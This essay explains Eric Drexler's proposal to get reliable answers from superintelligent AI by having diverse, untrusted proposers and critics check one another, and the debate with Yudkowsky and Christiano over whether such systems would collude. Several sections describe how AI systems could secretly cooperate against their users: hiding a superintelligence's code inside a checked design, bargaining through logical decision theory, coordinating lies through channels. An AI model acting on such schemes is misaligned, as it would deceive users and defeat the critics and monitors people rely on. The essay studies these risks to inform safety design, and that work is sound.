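# Eric Drexler's "Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion"

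## What problem does the post address, and where does it come from?

Eric Drexler posted the essay "Applying Superintelligence Without Collusion" in late 2022 on LessWrong, a discussion site with a long-standing interest in AI risk, and on its more technical sister site, the Alignment Forum. He argues that people could get reliable answers from AI systems far more capable than humans even if they couldn't trust any single one. They would have several dissimilar systems propose answers and look for faults in one another's, under conditions that make it hard for the systems to collude against their users. Drexler is an engineer who wrote the founding books on molecular nanotechnology and later worked on AI at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute.

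### The untrusted adviser

Some of the questions people would most like to ask a very capable AI system are about AI safety. Drexler's recurring example is a war game. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI* (2025), a later essay that reprints the argument, he imagines AI systems in a simulator searching for military strategies of destruction and power, while competing systems search for ways to thwart those strategies by acting first. People could then decide which defences to build.

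An AI system that only answers questions is an oracle, a term Drexler credits to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. An oracle can influence events because people act on its answers, even though it looks safer than a system that acts in the world directly. Alignment is the degree to which an AI system pursues what its developers or users intend. Training may leave a poorly aligned oracle with goals that nobody chose, and it may shade its answers to serve them, for example by recommending a safety test that it can already pass. Users will struggle to catch this by checking the reasoning, because they turned to the oracle for reasoning they couldn't do themselves.

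The obvious remedy is to get a second opinion, as a company does when it hires an auditor to check its accountant's work. Developers could combine several AI systems, or components, with different jobs, such as a proposer that offers answers and a critic that looks for faults in them. The critic does not have to be trustworthy in general, as long as it exposes the proposer's false answers.

But the critic is as untrusted as the proposer. If both would gain from deceiving the user, the critic can approve the false answer, and a second critic checking the first may do the same. Collusion occurs when AI systems that are meant to check or compete with one another instead cooperate to deceive or harm their users. Many writers on AI risk have held that sufficiently capable systems would always collude, a view that Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, defended in the comments under Drexler's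 post. On that view, a group of untrusted oracles is no better than one, and nobody can safely use superintelligent advice until someone works out how to align a single system.

Drexler disputes the claim that superintelligent AI systems would always collude. He assumes that developers can build systems that answer questions with superintelligent competence, and that they can control what information reaches each system during its development and use. He does not assume that the systems are honest. His argument depends heavily on control of information because designers must impose the conditions that he expects to hinder collusion, such as variety among the systems and limits on their communication.

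Drexler writes about systems that perform tasks at a superintelligent level, whether or not they are minds with goals of their own. Other writers on the subject commonly speak of "a superintelligence", as if it were a creature. In a reply collected in *All of Eric Drexler's Comments + Replies*, he wrote that intelligence is a property, like the capacity to predict or to solve problems, and that talk of superintelligences turns it into a thing. Drexler (2019) discusses the example of machine translation at length in *Reframing Superintelligence*. A good translation system would benefit from knowing about chemistry, sport and human motives, but it only turns one string of text into another.

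The distinction matters for collusion because a component with no aims beyond the sentence it is processing has no reason to collude. Drexler thinks that many useful systems will be like this, but his argument does not depend on it. He assumes for the sake of argument that the components have undesirable goals and asks whether they could successfully pursue them together.

### From a conversation with Minsky to three published versions

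The idea is much older than the post. In a footnote to *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, Drexler recalls that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, urged him to publish it around 1990, and he apologises for any confusion his delay in publishing may have caused. Minsky had chaired Drexler's doctoral committee, as Drexler mentioned in a 2018 talk, also called *Reframing Superintelligence*. The account of their conversation rests on Drexler's memory some 35 years later. By his summary, the concept Minsky liked was already the present one, which is to engineer checks and balances among diverse AI systems that are untrustworthy but robustly fail to cooperate, and to take trustworthy answers from the whole.

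The first published version is Section 20 of the Future of Humanity Institute's 2019 technical report, a section of about four pages titled "Collusion among superintelligent oracles can readily be avoided". The 2022 post adapts that section, and the 2025 essay reprints the adapted text with new framing. Most of the wording and the conclusion carry over, but several changes affect the argument.

The 2019 text contrasts five conditions that favour collusion with five that disrupt it, and none of the ten concerns communication. In 2022 Drexler added a sixth pair, which contrasts free communication among all components with communication through a few limited channels. He also wrote in 2019 that the potential for successful collusion falls as the number of actors rises, but in the later versions he claims only that more actors *can* make collusion harder. The weaker claim is easier to defend,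 because twenty actors that are all copies of one model are not independent.

Drexler also changed how he describes the components. In 2019 he wrote of building a trustworthy whole from systems that might have incentives to deceive. The 2022 summary adds that the method works by "leveraging imperfect alignment achieved at the level of individual systems". The method therefore uses partial success in aligning single systems, and Drexler told a commenter that he saw his approach and work on such alignment as complementary. The post also adds an afterword on the burden of proof, in which Drexler claims that some arrangements resist collusion, so describing one that fails does not refute him.

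The 2025 essay drops the afterword, which quoted a 2015 essay in which the alignment researcher Paul Christiano asked people who think collusion is inevitable to state their assumptions. Drexler instead asks a game-theoretic question: what would make collusion a losing strategy for even the most self-interested superintelligent AI? He also concludes that nobody should argue for restricting AI development on the grounds that safety is impossible without a breakthrough in alignment. He still calls progress in alignment extraordinarily important, partly because better-aligned AI is more useful and useful AI will be critical to safety.

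In the new framing, Drexler defines an oracle as a "non-agentic" question-answering system. This is in slight tension with the reprinted argument, which treats oracles as actors that might deceive. The two are consistent if the definition describes what he expects of a well-built oracle and the collusion argument is meant for cases where that expectation fails, though he does not say so.

### Comprehensive AI Services

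Section 20 is part of Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, a larger work with a different main thesis. Drexler argues there against picturing advanced AI as a single rational agent that pursues its goals across the whole world and improves itself until nobody can stop it. He proposes looking instead at how developers produce AI systems and what the systems do. Research and development consists of tasks, and AI can automate more and more of them, including the tasks of AI research. The result is a growing stock of services, including the service of developing new services. Drexler calls this model Comprehensive AI Services, or CAIS. In this model, general intelligence belongs to the stock of services as a whole. Developers could still build general agents, but these would be one kind of product among others, and progress in AI would not depend on them.

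CAIS and the collusion argument both replace one system with many, but they answer different questions. CAIS describes a form that advanced AI could take and recommends it. The collusion argument concerns what happens when capable systems of any form are used to check one another. If laboratories built twenty general agents, each far beyond human ability, and used them to answer questions, CAIS would have been a poor forecast. The collusion argument would still apply wherever designers could meet its conditions.

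CAIS depends on Section 20's argument about collusion more than that argument depends on CAIS. In a later section of the report, on human guidance of AI development, Drexler proposes that AI systems should criticise and monitor the plans of other AI systems of comparable ability. He says collusion need not defeat this even at superintelligent levels of competence, and cites Section 20 in support. If that section is wrong, part of the case for CAIS's safety fails.

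In July 2022, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute reviewed several research plans by arguing with imaginary versions of their proponents, and warned that he might be misrepresenting them. He presented his imaginary Drexler with a dilemma. If developers split AI into separate services, either the services lack the core of intelligence and are too weak to matter, or one of them has enough general intelligence to bring back the whole alignment problem. Soares said the plan tries to avoid the central difficulty and leaves it unsolved.

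*An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, by a researcher who writes as davidad, proposes using software to formally verify an AI system's policy against a mathematical model of the world. In the comments, davidad tried to anticipate Soares's response. He quoted Soares's dilemma in one comment, and in another he posted a passage that the language model GPT-3.5 had written in imitation of Soares. Drexler replied to the dilemma but attributed it to "GTP-Nate", apparently thinking the model had written it, though the words were almost exactly Soares's own.

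The mistaken label does not affect the reply. Drexler wrote that the objection confuses the features of the services model with the argument about collusion, which does not depend on limiting intelligence. He is right. The first half of the dilemma, that the components will be too weak, does not apply because the argument allows them to be as capable as anyone likes. The second half describes a highly capable component that nobody has managed to align, which is the case the argument starts from. It leaves open whether the other components would expose the unaligned one.

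The reply does not resolve another of Soares's worries. He expected AI systems outside any such arrangement to grow powerful and end the world before people working with separated services could prevent it. Such a system would not need to collude with others, so a guarantee against collusion would not stop it.

### The agency architecture

Drexler now presents the collusion argument as part of a design he calls the agency architecture, which divides a large undertaking among roles much as an organisation does. Generative AI models compete to propose and criticise plans. People choose among the plans, advised by AI systems that compete to point out problems. Specialised AI agents carry out the chosen plan in increments, within a budget and a schedule. Other systems monitor the work and report to people, who can revise the plan. When Drexler described the design earlier, as the open agency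 model, he cautioned that it specifies roles and relationships and does not limit how broadly competent the systems in those roles can be. (davidad's similarly named plan is a separate, more specific proposal.) Nearly every part of the design depends on the collusion argument, because people would have no real choice among plans if the models that propose them, the advisers and the monitors all worked together against the people in charge.

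### Drexler's search for earlier work

By 2022 Drexler believed that researchers had stayed away from a promising field because they assumed collusion was inevitable. Seven years after Christiano asked for an explicit argument, Drexler said he had still not seen one. In the post's last footnote, he says he searched the Alignment Forum for work on safety through multiple components and found no thriving research community and no well-developed concepts, though he grants that the idea was neither new nor entirely neglected.

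Drexler gives four examples. "(My understanding of) What Everyone in Technical Alignment is Doing and Why", a survey from August 2022, covered more than 20 research groups, and he judged that none was clearly moving toward his approach. Two posts from May and June 2022, in the series Pragmatic AI Safety, came closer. They mentioned watchdog systems, lie detectors, filters for power-seeking actions, and the possibility of several superintelligent agents restraining a rogue one. They also reported, without endorsing it, the claim that any two agents able to reason about each other will necessarily collude. In "An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI", from May 2020, Drexler found only efforts to align individual systems. Even its version of debate, a method in which AI systems argue against each other so that a human judge can assess their claims, had a system arguing with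 a copy of itself.

A search of one forum is modest evidence, and readers of the post disputed the explanation more than the finding. One commenter doubted that a belief in inevitable collusion had caused the neglect. He suggested that researchers avoid topics few others work on because the work is lonely and brings few citations. Drexler agreed that this contributed strongly to the neglect, but said claims of impossibility had started it. He added that interest in composite systems was by then growing. Another commenter, Vladimir Nesov, thought the field only looked neglected. He wrote that people in many areas had hoped to get good results from arrangements of diverse, competing and flawed systems, and that this often had not worked. Drexler answered that what works depends greatly on how capable the systems are, and that his problem assumes potentially superintelligent systems, which were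 not available in those earlier attempts.

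## How is collusion supposed to be prevented?

Drexler lists six conditions that make collusion easier (A1 to A6), their opposites, which make it harder (B1 to B6), and ordinary engineering choices that he expects to bring about those opposites (C1 to C6). The table shortens his wording.

| | Favours collusion (A) | Hinders collusion (B) | Engineering choice (C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Few components | Many components | Several different systems propose competing answers |
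| 2 | Partial collusion is enough | Collusion fails unless it is complete | Varied critics look for faults, and any one might expose a lie |
| 3 | Similar histories and objectives | Different histories, opposed objectives | Proposers and critics compete |
| 4 | Any two components can communicate | Information passes through a few limited channels | Designers plan a sparse set of connections |
| 5 | Repeated decisions, visible actions | Single decisions, limited visibility | Fixed models handle a series of problems |
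| 6 | All components know these circumstances | Components lack shared knowledge of them | Each system learns what its own task requires |

Builders have reasons unrelated to collusion for making each engineering choice, such as getting better answers or more stable results. Drexler thinks they could widely adopt the whole arrangement because they would want most of it anyway.

### What each condition does

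The more components a deception requires, the more there are that might expose it. But larger numbers help prevent collusion only if a single defector, a component that exposes the false answer, can ruin the deception. Suppose eleven systems vote on an answer and the user accepts the majority's choice. Six liars are then enough, even if the other five object. If the user instead investigates every objection, all eleven must lie. Drexler expects many components to be involved because users will ask several systems for answers. Critics such as auditors and red teams, whose job is to attack a plan to find its weaknesses, make deception vulnerable to a single defector.

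A commenter on the post argued that AI systems would have an incentive to defect from collusion. Users would stop running a model they caught lying, so if any one of 20 other systems told the truth, a system that kept lying would be dropped and the truthful one would stay in use. This assumes that the systems aim to stay in use and that the user can tell which system was right.

Diversity among AI components makes it more likely that one of them will defect from a collusive arrangement. Components with the same training history and aims would gain from the same lies and would tend to miss the same errors. A critic whose goal is to find faults gains from exposing the system that made the proposal. Developers can train a critic for that goal, but getting it to actually pursue the goal is a milder version of the alignment problem, because the critic only has to care about finding faults enough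 to report them.

Colluding systems also have to coordinate their deception. If a proposer fabricates a safety result, the critics must know not to challenge it, and unless they can work that out separately, someone has to tell them. Engineers already limit which parts of a large system exchange data, because every connection is a dependency that can cause trouble elsewhere. davidad, who finds Drexler's case convincing but thinks preventing collusion takes careful design and many components, uses an especially narrow channel in his own plan, where an AI system only gives a search algorithm hints about where to look. The algorithm verifies every result itself, so a bad hint slows the search without making its answer wrong, and the AI system has little room to use the hints to coordinate with others.

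Repetition helps conspirators because they can reward loyalty and punish betrayal in later rounds, if they can see what the others did. Drexler proposes to prevent this by making each decision a single round. Developers often freeze a trained model and apply the same version to one problem after another, because they want consistent results. Each answer is then a separate decision by a system that does not remember the earlier ones. In 2019 Drexler described such systems as "fixed (hence memory-free)". He later wrote only that their decisions are history-blind "in effect", which is easier to defend because a frozen model can still read a record of past exchanges if someone puts one in its input.

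A footnote adds that the components do not need a shared clock. Engineers who need reproducible results withhold the time from programs, because programs that respond to it can behave differently on each run. Components without a clock also can't agree to start deceiving at a set moment. In a comment, Drexler added that auditors can save a system's state and re-run it from that point many times, varying the conditions to see what else it would have done.

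Finally, systems need information about their situation to collude. A proposer with no information about how many critics will read its answer, or whether any of them is on its side, can't tell whether a lie is likely to be caught. Drexler expects developers to give each system the information its task requires, often without describing the general circumstances. One comment under the post adds that a system that sees only a question can't tell whether it is in use or still in training, where it would be corrected for a wrong answer.

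Large language models complicate efforts to limit what AI systems know, because they learn a great deal about the world from their training text. Drexler's footnote on this point cites the view that such models are simulators, which can imitate agents without having goals of their own. That is a reason to doubt that they would collude, but they would still have the knowledge.

In both later versions, Drexler calls conditions B1 to B5 practical but does not mention B6. This is probably a leftover from the 2019 list, in which shared knowledge was the fifth and last pair. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he extended the matching remark about engineering choices to C6 but did not update the remark about conditions.

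### One proposer and ten critics

Drexler gives no numbers for this, so the ones in this example are made up for illustration. One proposer gives a false answer, and ten critics read it, any of which can expose it. Each critic stays silent with probability 0.5, either because it colludes or because it misses the error. If the critics are independent, the chance that all ten stay silent is 0.5 to the tenth power, or about 0.1%, so at least one critic almost always exposes the false answer.

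If there is also a 10% chance that a common cause, such as a flaw in shared training data, silences all ten critics at once, the chance that the lie gets through becomes 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5¹⁰, or about 10%. With a hundred critics it is still about 10%. After the first handful, adding critics gains the user almost nothing, and the user can reduce the risk further only by making the common cause less likely, for example by using more diverse critics.

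Critics also challenge honest answers by mistake. If each raises a false alarm 5% of the time, independently of the others, at least one of the ten will challenge about 40% of honest answers (1 − 0.95¹⁰). If one answer in a hundred is false, about 41 in every hundred will draw a challenge, and only one of those will be false. A user who rejects every challenged answer therefore loses about two fifths of the honest ones. This policy also gives every critic a veto, which a critic with its own aims could use to suppress answers.

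Requiring two critics to object reduces false alarms to about 9% of honest answers. But if the critics are independent, about 1% of lies then get through, ten times as many as before, and one honest critic can no longer raise the alarm if the other nine collude.

Accusations therefore have to be checkable. A critic that points to the faulty line in a proof, or supplies an input that crashes a program, gives the user something to test without trusting any of the systems. Many questions don't allow this kind of test. For example, a forecast of how a rival power would respond to a new weapon may be wrong without containing any step that a person can check. If two superintelligent-level systems disagree about the forecast, the user may not be able to tell which is right.

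Another commenter doubted that having more actors makes collusion harder, citing *The Dictator's Handbook* by Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith. The commenter's argument was that authoritarian rulers purge their inner circles to keep them small, because a rebel can more easily gather enough support for a coup in a larger circle. Drexler asked whether the commenter meant that more actors *cannot* make collusion harder. He wrote that defectors are a problem for large conspiracies even among humans, and that designers can deliberately make AI systems different from one another. The commenter accepted this and said there are examples of more actors making collusion harder and of more actors making it easier.

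A coup, by contrast, needs only part of the circle. Suppose it takes three plotters, and each member independently has a 50% chance of being willing. The chance of finding at least three willing members is 50% in a circle of five and about 95% in a circle of ten. If the plot needs everyone, the chances are 3% and 0.1%. Adding components makes collusion harder only where partial collusion fails, so B1 helps little without B2.

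### Evidence from human sellers

One reader of the post remarked that B1 to B6 together describe a market economy, whose participants can't foresee how the economy as a whole will develop. Economists study collusion in small laboratory markets, where they can vary two of Drexler's conditions, the number of actors and their freedom to communicate.

Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, reviewed earlier experiments and ran new ones with two to five firms. Participants chose how much to produce, and they could collude by holding output down. Huck and colleagues found some collusion with two firms and none with four or five. Groups of three tended to produce what theory predicts for firms that each pursue their own profit. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth later ran such markets for 1,200 rounds to test whether more time would change the result. Pairs gradually began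 to collude, but no group of four became permanently collusive.

Those experiments tested collusion without communication. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, also varied whether sellers could communicate. They put 168 students at the University of Exeter into markets of two, four, six or eight sellers. In each round, every seller named a price from 0 to 100. The cheapest seller supplied the whole market, and sellers who tied for cheapest shared it. Sellers had no production costs. Those who considered only the current round would undercut each other until the price reached 0 or 1, whereas colluding sellers could all charge 100. In the main experiment, the groups played 29 rounds without communicating and then 24 rounds with a minute of typed chat before each decision. Average selling prices, excluding the first five rounds, were as follows.

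| Sellers in the market | Without chat | With chat |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.4 | 93.5 |
| 4 | 6.0 | 81.3 |
| 6 | 2.5 | 65.0 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 55.2 |

Prices fell as the number of sellers rose, with or without chat, but all 24 markets had higher prices once the sellers could talk. Without chat, collusion almost disappeared with four sellers. Eight sellers who could chat kept prices slightly above those of two who couldn't. Adding components may therefore give much less protection against collusion if they are free to talk. *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence* (Fonseca, Li and Normann, 2018) made a similar comparison with sellers who chose quantities, and again found that, without talking, pairs collude more easily than larger groups.

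A short calculation shows why collusion should be harder to sustain with more players and in one-off decisions. If *n* sellers share a monopoly profit *M* in every round, each gets *M*/*n*. A seller who undercuts the rest takes nearly all of *M* once, then earns nothing because the others retaliate. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Continuing to share is worth *M*/(*n*(1 − δ)) in total, which is at least *M* only if δ is at least (*n* − 1)/*n*. This threshold is 0.5 for two sellers, 0.75 for four and 0.875 for eight. A single decision has no next round, so δ is zero and undercutting is always more profitable. This is the reasoning behind B5, though it assumes that each player treats the others' choices as independent of its own, which conflicts with some theories of rational choice.

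The human sellers colluded more than the calculation allows. After round 20 of each phase, the chance of another round was five in six, or about 0.83. If δ is set to that chance, it is below the threshold for eight sellers, but eight sellers who could chat averaged 55.2.

Fonseca and Normann also ran six four-seller markets in the opposite order, with chat first. After the chat closed, those sellers still averaged 67.0, against 6.0 for sellers who had not yet talked. Experience alone did not explain this, since groups that never chatted averaged only 5.7 in their second phase. With six markets on each side, the comparison is borderline (p = 0.055), but it suggests that limiting communication has a weakness, because closing a channel does not undo an agreement the parties have already made. Frozen components that keep no record of earlier work would have no such agreement to carry over, unless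 they had learned to cooperate while training together.

The experiments only partly match Drexler's conditions. As B2 requires, one seller could spoil the collusion by undercutting the rest. That seller profited immediately, whereas a critic gains from exposing a lie only if its developers have arranged for it to. In other respects, collusion was easier for the sellers than it would be for Drexler's components, because the sellers had identical interests, knew the rules, saw every price and met the same partners repeatedly. Silent groups of four or more still failed to collude, which supports Drexler. But the sellers were students, so the experiments don't show whether far more capable systems would need to talk to collude.

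### What an existence claim gives a builder

Drexler opposes the claim that every arrangement of superintelligent-level systems will collude. One arrangement that doesn't collude is enough to refute this claim, however many others do, which is why he sets the burden of proof as he does in his afterword.

One commenter raised four practical doubts. Copies of a model may collude, models deployed over the internet will be hard to keep apart, and language models share most of their knowledge. One large model may also outperform a team of smaller ones, which would give builders less reason to use a team. Drexler restated each doubt in logical notation, as a claim that one of his mechanisms might not work for some models, channels or tasks. He thought the doubts were important to anyone building such systems, but "not too worrisome".

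The commenter found this standard unhelpful because people have to choose which approaches to pursue, and evidence that one will probably fail is useful even if it isn't proof. Drexler agreed that such considerations need weighing. He replied that his approach does not compete with work on aligning single systems, and that it was a strong candidate for investment because it had been neglected.

Yudkowsky granted the existence claim. He wrote that the space of possible minds is so wide that some set of 20 superintelligences must include one that would defect against the others. He thought the harder question was which minds developers can produce with present training methods before it is too late.

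Drexler makes a weaker claim, that some arrangement avoids collusion, and a stronger one, in the title of Section 20, that people can *readily* avoid it. The reply about logical form defends only the weaker claim. The commenter's doubts bear directly on the stronger one, because how easily people can avoid collusion depends on the systems they are likely to build.

Drexler lists conditions that each tend to hinder collusion and infers that together they can effectively prevent it, but he does not specify one complete arrangement and show that it works. In a footnote, he observes that we can be highly confident a property holds without being able to prove it formally. This is reasonable, but he told Yudkowsky that dismissing a promising approach calls for "something like a theorem". Holding critics to a higher standard makes sense when deciding whether to do the research, since abandoning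 a whole line of work needs more justification than exploring it, but it makes less sense when deciding whether to act on an oracle's answer.

Drexler gives builders a list of things to vary and some reason to expect that a good combination exists. The list does not specify how different two systems must be or how narrow a channel must be. It also includes no test to distinguish honest critics from critics that have all agreed to behave well during tests.

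Drexler answers those who would rather play safe and assume that all AI systems collude by arguing that using several components could make people safer. He is right about cases where people would have followed the proposer's advice anyway, since a useless critic leaves them no worse off. But people who would otherwise have ignored the advice could end up acting on a lie because ten critics raised no objection.

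## Would very capable systems cooperate anyway?

Yudkowsky objects that sufficiently intelligent systems will get around Drexler's conditions if they have a reason to. In a comment on the post, he wrote that if twenty entities far smarter than their users would all do better by cooperating, the users show "a certain hubris" in thinking they can make the entities defect. Each entity could simply model the range of minds the others might have, estimate how likely they are to cooperate, and cooperate if the estimate is high enough.

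Earlier in 2022 he had made the same argument in a list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. If twenty superintelligences with different goals shared a world with humanity, he wrote, they would naturally cooperate with each other and leave humanity out. People could not join the agreement because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code, so they could not tell whether it would keep to the agreement.

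### The designer and the checker

In Yudkowsky's example, one AI system designs nanotechnology and another checks the designs for danger. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples, and the checker with paperclips. The designer can commit to giving half the universe to any checker that approves its design, even if it doesn't know what the checker wants. If the checker can verify that commitment, both gain when it approves a dangerous design.

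The checker still needs a reason to believe that the designer will reward it after winning. Yudkowsky's answer draws on logical decision theory, a family of theories in which an agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its reasoning everywhere that reasoning runs. For example, suppose two copies of one program are in separate rooms, each deciding whether to betray the other. On a more familiar view, neither copy can affect the other's choice, so each should betray if betrayal leaves it better off whatever the other does. Under logical decision theory, each copy treats its choice as the result of a calculation that both are running, so either both will cooperate or both will betray. Since they prefer mutual cooperation, they cooperate without communicating.

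Suppose the checker is not a copy of the designer but can predict the designer's later actions from its code, and approves designs only from designers that will return the favor. The designer then does best by being one that returns the favor.

Yudkowsky also offered a version without logical decision theory. The designer hides the code for a new superintelligence inside its design, and this superintelligence will divide the universe between the two systems. The checker can read the code and see that it will honour the split, but the human users can't. Limits on communication do little to stop this, because the checker has to see the design that contains the message. The trick requires a checker that wants a share of the universe. A critic that cares only about finding faults in the current design would report the hidden code.

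### Christiano's cookie game

Paul Christiano had already examined how hard it is to rule out such bargains in *On heterogeneous objectives* (2015). He was answering Yudkowsky's remark that people who can't accomplish a goal safely with one AI system shouldn't imagine they can do it with two or more. Christiano disagreed, but he thought collusion was probably the most principled reason for scepticism and tried to state that argument as strongly as he could.

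He imagined two agents that each have a chance to steal a cookie every day. A successful theft is worth 1 to the thief. If the other agent stops the theft, it gets 1 and the thief loses 2. An agent always gains by stopping a theft, so it seems that no cookies will ever be stolen.

If both agents steal and neither interferes, each gets 1. An agent that steals and also stops its partner gets 2, so betrayal has the higher payoff in a single round. Repetition can reverse this. Christiano does not work out the numbers, but the calculation follows the one for sellers sharing a market, with δ again the weight on the next round's payoff. If any betrayal ends the thefts, continued collusion is worth 1 + δ + δ² + …, or 1/(1 − δ), while betrayal is worth 2 once and nothing afterwards. Collusion therefore holds if 1/(1 − δ) ≥ 2, or δ ≥ 1/2, which is the same threshold as for two sellers.

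Designers can respond by letting the agents meet only once. Christiano considers a series of such fixes and finds a possible loophole in each.

| What the designers rule out | How the agents might still collude |
|---|---|
| Binding promises | They reward loyalty and punish betrayal over repeated rounds |
| Repeated rounds | They see each other's reasoning, and commit themselves by altering their own beliefs or policies |
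| Visible reasoning | They communicate, or treat anything they can observe about each other as a message |
| Communication and observation | They predict each other from knowing how each one thinks |
| Decision methods that make such predictions useful | One runs a simulation of the other |

Logical decision theory opens the fourth loophole, which depends on whether training produced agents that pick the most rewarding *policy to have* or the most rewarding *action* in the situation they face. Christiano limits the last loophole to agents that treat simpler explanations of their experience as more probable, but he does not explain it. Presumably such an agent might conclude that it is inside the other agent's simulation and so have a reason to please the simulator.

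He did not know whether there were more loopholes. He compared the designers' position to relying on a system that wants a cookie but can't jump high enough to reach it. They would have to think of every tactic it might try. On this view, a cautious designer who trains one part of a system for one goal and another part for a different goal should assume that the whole system will pursue some mixture of the two.

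The game also gives a rough idea of how well systems would have to predict one another to collude in a single round. An agent that steals and lets its partner steal gains 1 if the partner does the same and loses 2 if the partner stops it, so colluding is worthwhile only if the agent is at least two-thirds sure of its partner. With nineteen partners, any one of which can stop the theft, the agent has to be about 98% sure of each if their choices are independent. This favours Drexler's combination of many components and sensitivity to a single defector. The protection is much weaker if the systems all reason alike, because one correct prediction then covers all nineteen.

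### What training rewards

Christiano did not find his own case for worry convincing. Agents can exploit the loopholes if they choose their overall behavior for its long-run payoff, but he doubted that ordinary training produces such agents when developers train a system on one action at a time.

His main example is stochastic gradient descent, the standard method for training neural networks. The system receives an input and produces an output, and a formula called the loss measures how bad the output was. The method then changes the system slightly in a way that would have reduced the loss on that input. It gives no credit for making later inputs easier, and so none for helping a partner that will return the help later.

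Christiano supports this with a known guarantee. Over many rounds, the system's total loss is no worse than that of any fixed alternative, up to a small regret. In symbols, if ℓᵢ is the loss in round *i*, *fᵢ* the trained system in that round and *f′* any fixed alternative, then

Σ ℓᵢ(*fᵢ*) ≤ Σ ℓᵢ(*f′*) + *R*,

where the regret *R* grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

In the cookie game, a system that colludes for 1,000 days earns 1,000. An alternative that steals and stops every theft would earn 2,000 against the same record of the partner's actions. The gap stays at 1 a day, so the guarantee rules out permanent collusion. The comparison ignores that the partner would have retaliated, and it counts gains from stopping thefts that the partner attempted only because the system had been letting them pass. Training of this sort therefore pushes a system to stop each theft as it comes,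 even if the system would earn more in the long run by tolerating them.

The guarantee assumes a convex problem, in which the loss is shaped like a single bowl and small downhill steps lead to the bottom. The loss of a large neural network does not have this shape. Christiano treated this difficulty as a separate matter but returned to it in his caveats. Training on a non-convex problem might produce an agent with goals, and that agent might use a decision theory that favours collusion. In 2015, he saw little reason to think this plausible. He added that if it did happen, developers would probably be unable to control the agent's values either.

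Reinforcement learning on long tasks is a harder case for Christiano's argument. Developers often reward a system for the result of a whole sequence of actions, so an early favour that wins a partner's help later can raise the reward. If they trained the cookie thieves on their totals for thirty days, training could strengthen tolerance. The guarantee might still discourage a sacrifice in one thirty-day run for the sake of the next, but not a sacrifice within a run. Christiano limited his claim accordingly, advising against combining agents with conflicting long-term goals and expecting anything except a compromise among those goals. He also noted that temporal-difference learning, which trains a system partly on its own predictions of future reward, might differ from gradient descent with respect to collusion, though he saw no sign that it was worse.

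The argument is therefore most useful as advice about how to train a critic. Scoring each verdict separately gives the critic little reason to trade favours with the proposer, but scoring it on the success of a long project they share may teach it to do so. Christiano also listed other measures, such as training systems on cases where they would predictably collude, and credited Drexler with recently raising most of them.

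Christiano returned to the subject in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), written partly in reply to Yudkowsky's list. He did not expect reasoning about code to matter much for early cooperation among AI systems, because their code will probably be so messy that they can study one another only as people study them, by watching behaviour and using similar tools. He also thought that Yudkowsky put too much weight on the systems' incentives. He argued that developers can search for a system that raises compelling objections to other systems' proposals, and let gradient descent select for it. He complained that Yudkowsky moved back and forth between claiming that AI systems will be inclined to cooperate and claiming that the behaviour developers can verify and select for will not work as a check, when his case needs both.

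Yudkowsky's list does include an argument for the second claim. Developers can train systems only in conditions where failure is survivable, and good behaviour there may not carry over to a much more capable system with new options. Christiano replied that developers don't need to make one great leap, because they can keep training systems as capability gradually rises. Much therefore depends on whether critics still raise objections when a successful deception would be worth far more to them than anything they encountered in training.

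### Do different goals make AI systems enemies?

Several commenters under Drexler's post hoped that conflict among the AI systems would prevent them from colluding. One argued that agents with unrelated long-term goals are in a zero-sum game, because each wants to control the future and only one can. On this view, any alliance would be temporary, and an AI system would have as much reason to side with humans as with another AI.

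Another commenter showed that the game is not zero-sum if people can shut both systems down. If each system values controlling the future at 1 and anything else at 0, the possible results are (1, 0), (0, 1) and, if people shut both down, (0, 0). An agreement to fight for control later at even odds is worth 0.5 to each system, which is better than shutdown. Even a system with a one-in-a-hundred chance of winning would prefer the agreement. In a zero-sum game, a system would lose as much from its rival's victory as it would gain from its own. The results would be (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (0, 0), and an agreement with even odds would be worth 0, the same as shutdown.

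The first commenter accepted the arithmetic but said he had not assumed that people could shut the systems down. Yudkowsky endorsed the other side of the exchange, which was right on this point. Drexler's proposal assumes that people are still in charge and can act on a warning, which is when two systems with unrelated goals would gain from both keeping quiet. To keep them from colluding, their goals have to do more than differ and must conflict over the answer they are asked to give.

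A commenter suggested creating that conflict by setting some systems to attack the others' work. Yudkowsky accepted that two systems with exactly opposite goals might have a reason to betray each other, but thought that giving them such goals would take far more control than present training allows. The commenter replied that a goal is easy to invert mathematically. Developers can easily invert the score they use in training, but the system may not end up pursuing that score. Christiano takes a middle position in *On heterogeneous objectives*. He argues that developers can make two learners' goals nearly opposed by putting them in a zero-sum game. Both learners might still gain by tampering with the game itself, but they would find it difficult to collude with so little to gain together.

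Some commenters expected friendlier alliances, in which several AI systems at least partly aligned with people would band together because they had the most in common. A commenter made the same argument in reply to *A Common-Sense Case For Mutually-Misaligned AGIs Allying Against Humans*, an essay about a world with many artificial general intelligences (AGIs). This may be a reason to expect humanity to survive, but it does not give users an oracle they can rely on. The commenter who defended this view under Drexler's post put little weight on a future in which people stay in charge and use AI systems as services.

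### The advantage of faster negotiation

*A Common-Sense Case* tries to show that AI systems would ally against people even without logical decision theory. It compares humanity to a tribe visited by two colonial powers that hate each other. A clever member of the tribe offers to help one power against the other. But the powers understand each other far better than the tribe understands either of them, and they meet far more often. Between the tribe's meetings with its chosen partner, the powers use its offer to bargain with each other, learn what it is planning and make each other better offers. Although they have no loyalty to each other, they eventually divide the territory between them, because the tribe is absent from most of the negotiations.

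The laboratory markets support the premise that communication matters. This makes the argument weaker against Drexler's design than against a world in which AI systems talk freely, because components that answer separate questions through a few narrow channels have no repeated meetings in which to offer each other a better deal than the users do.

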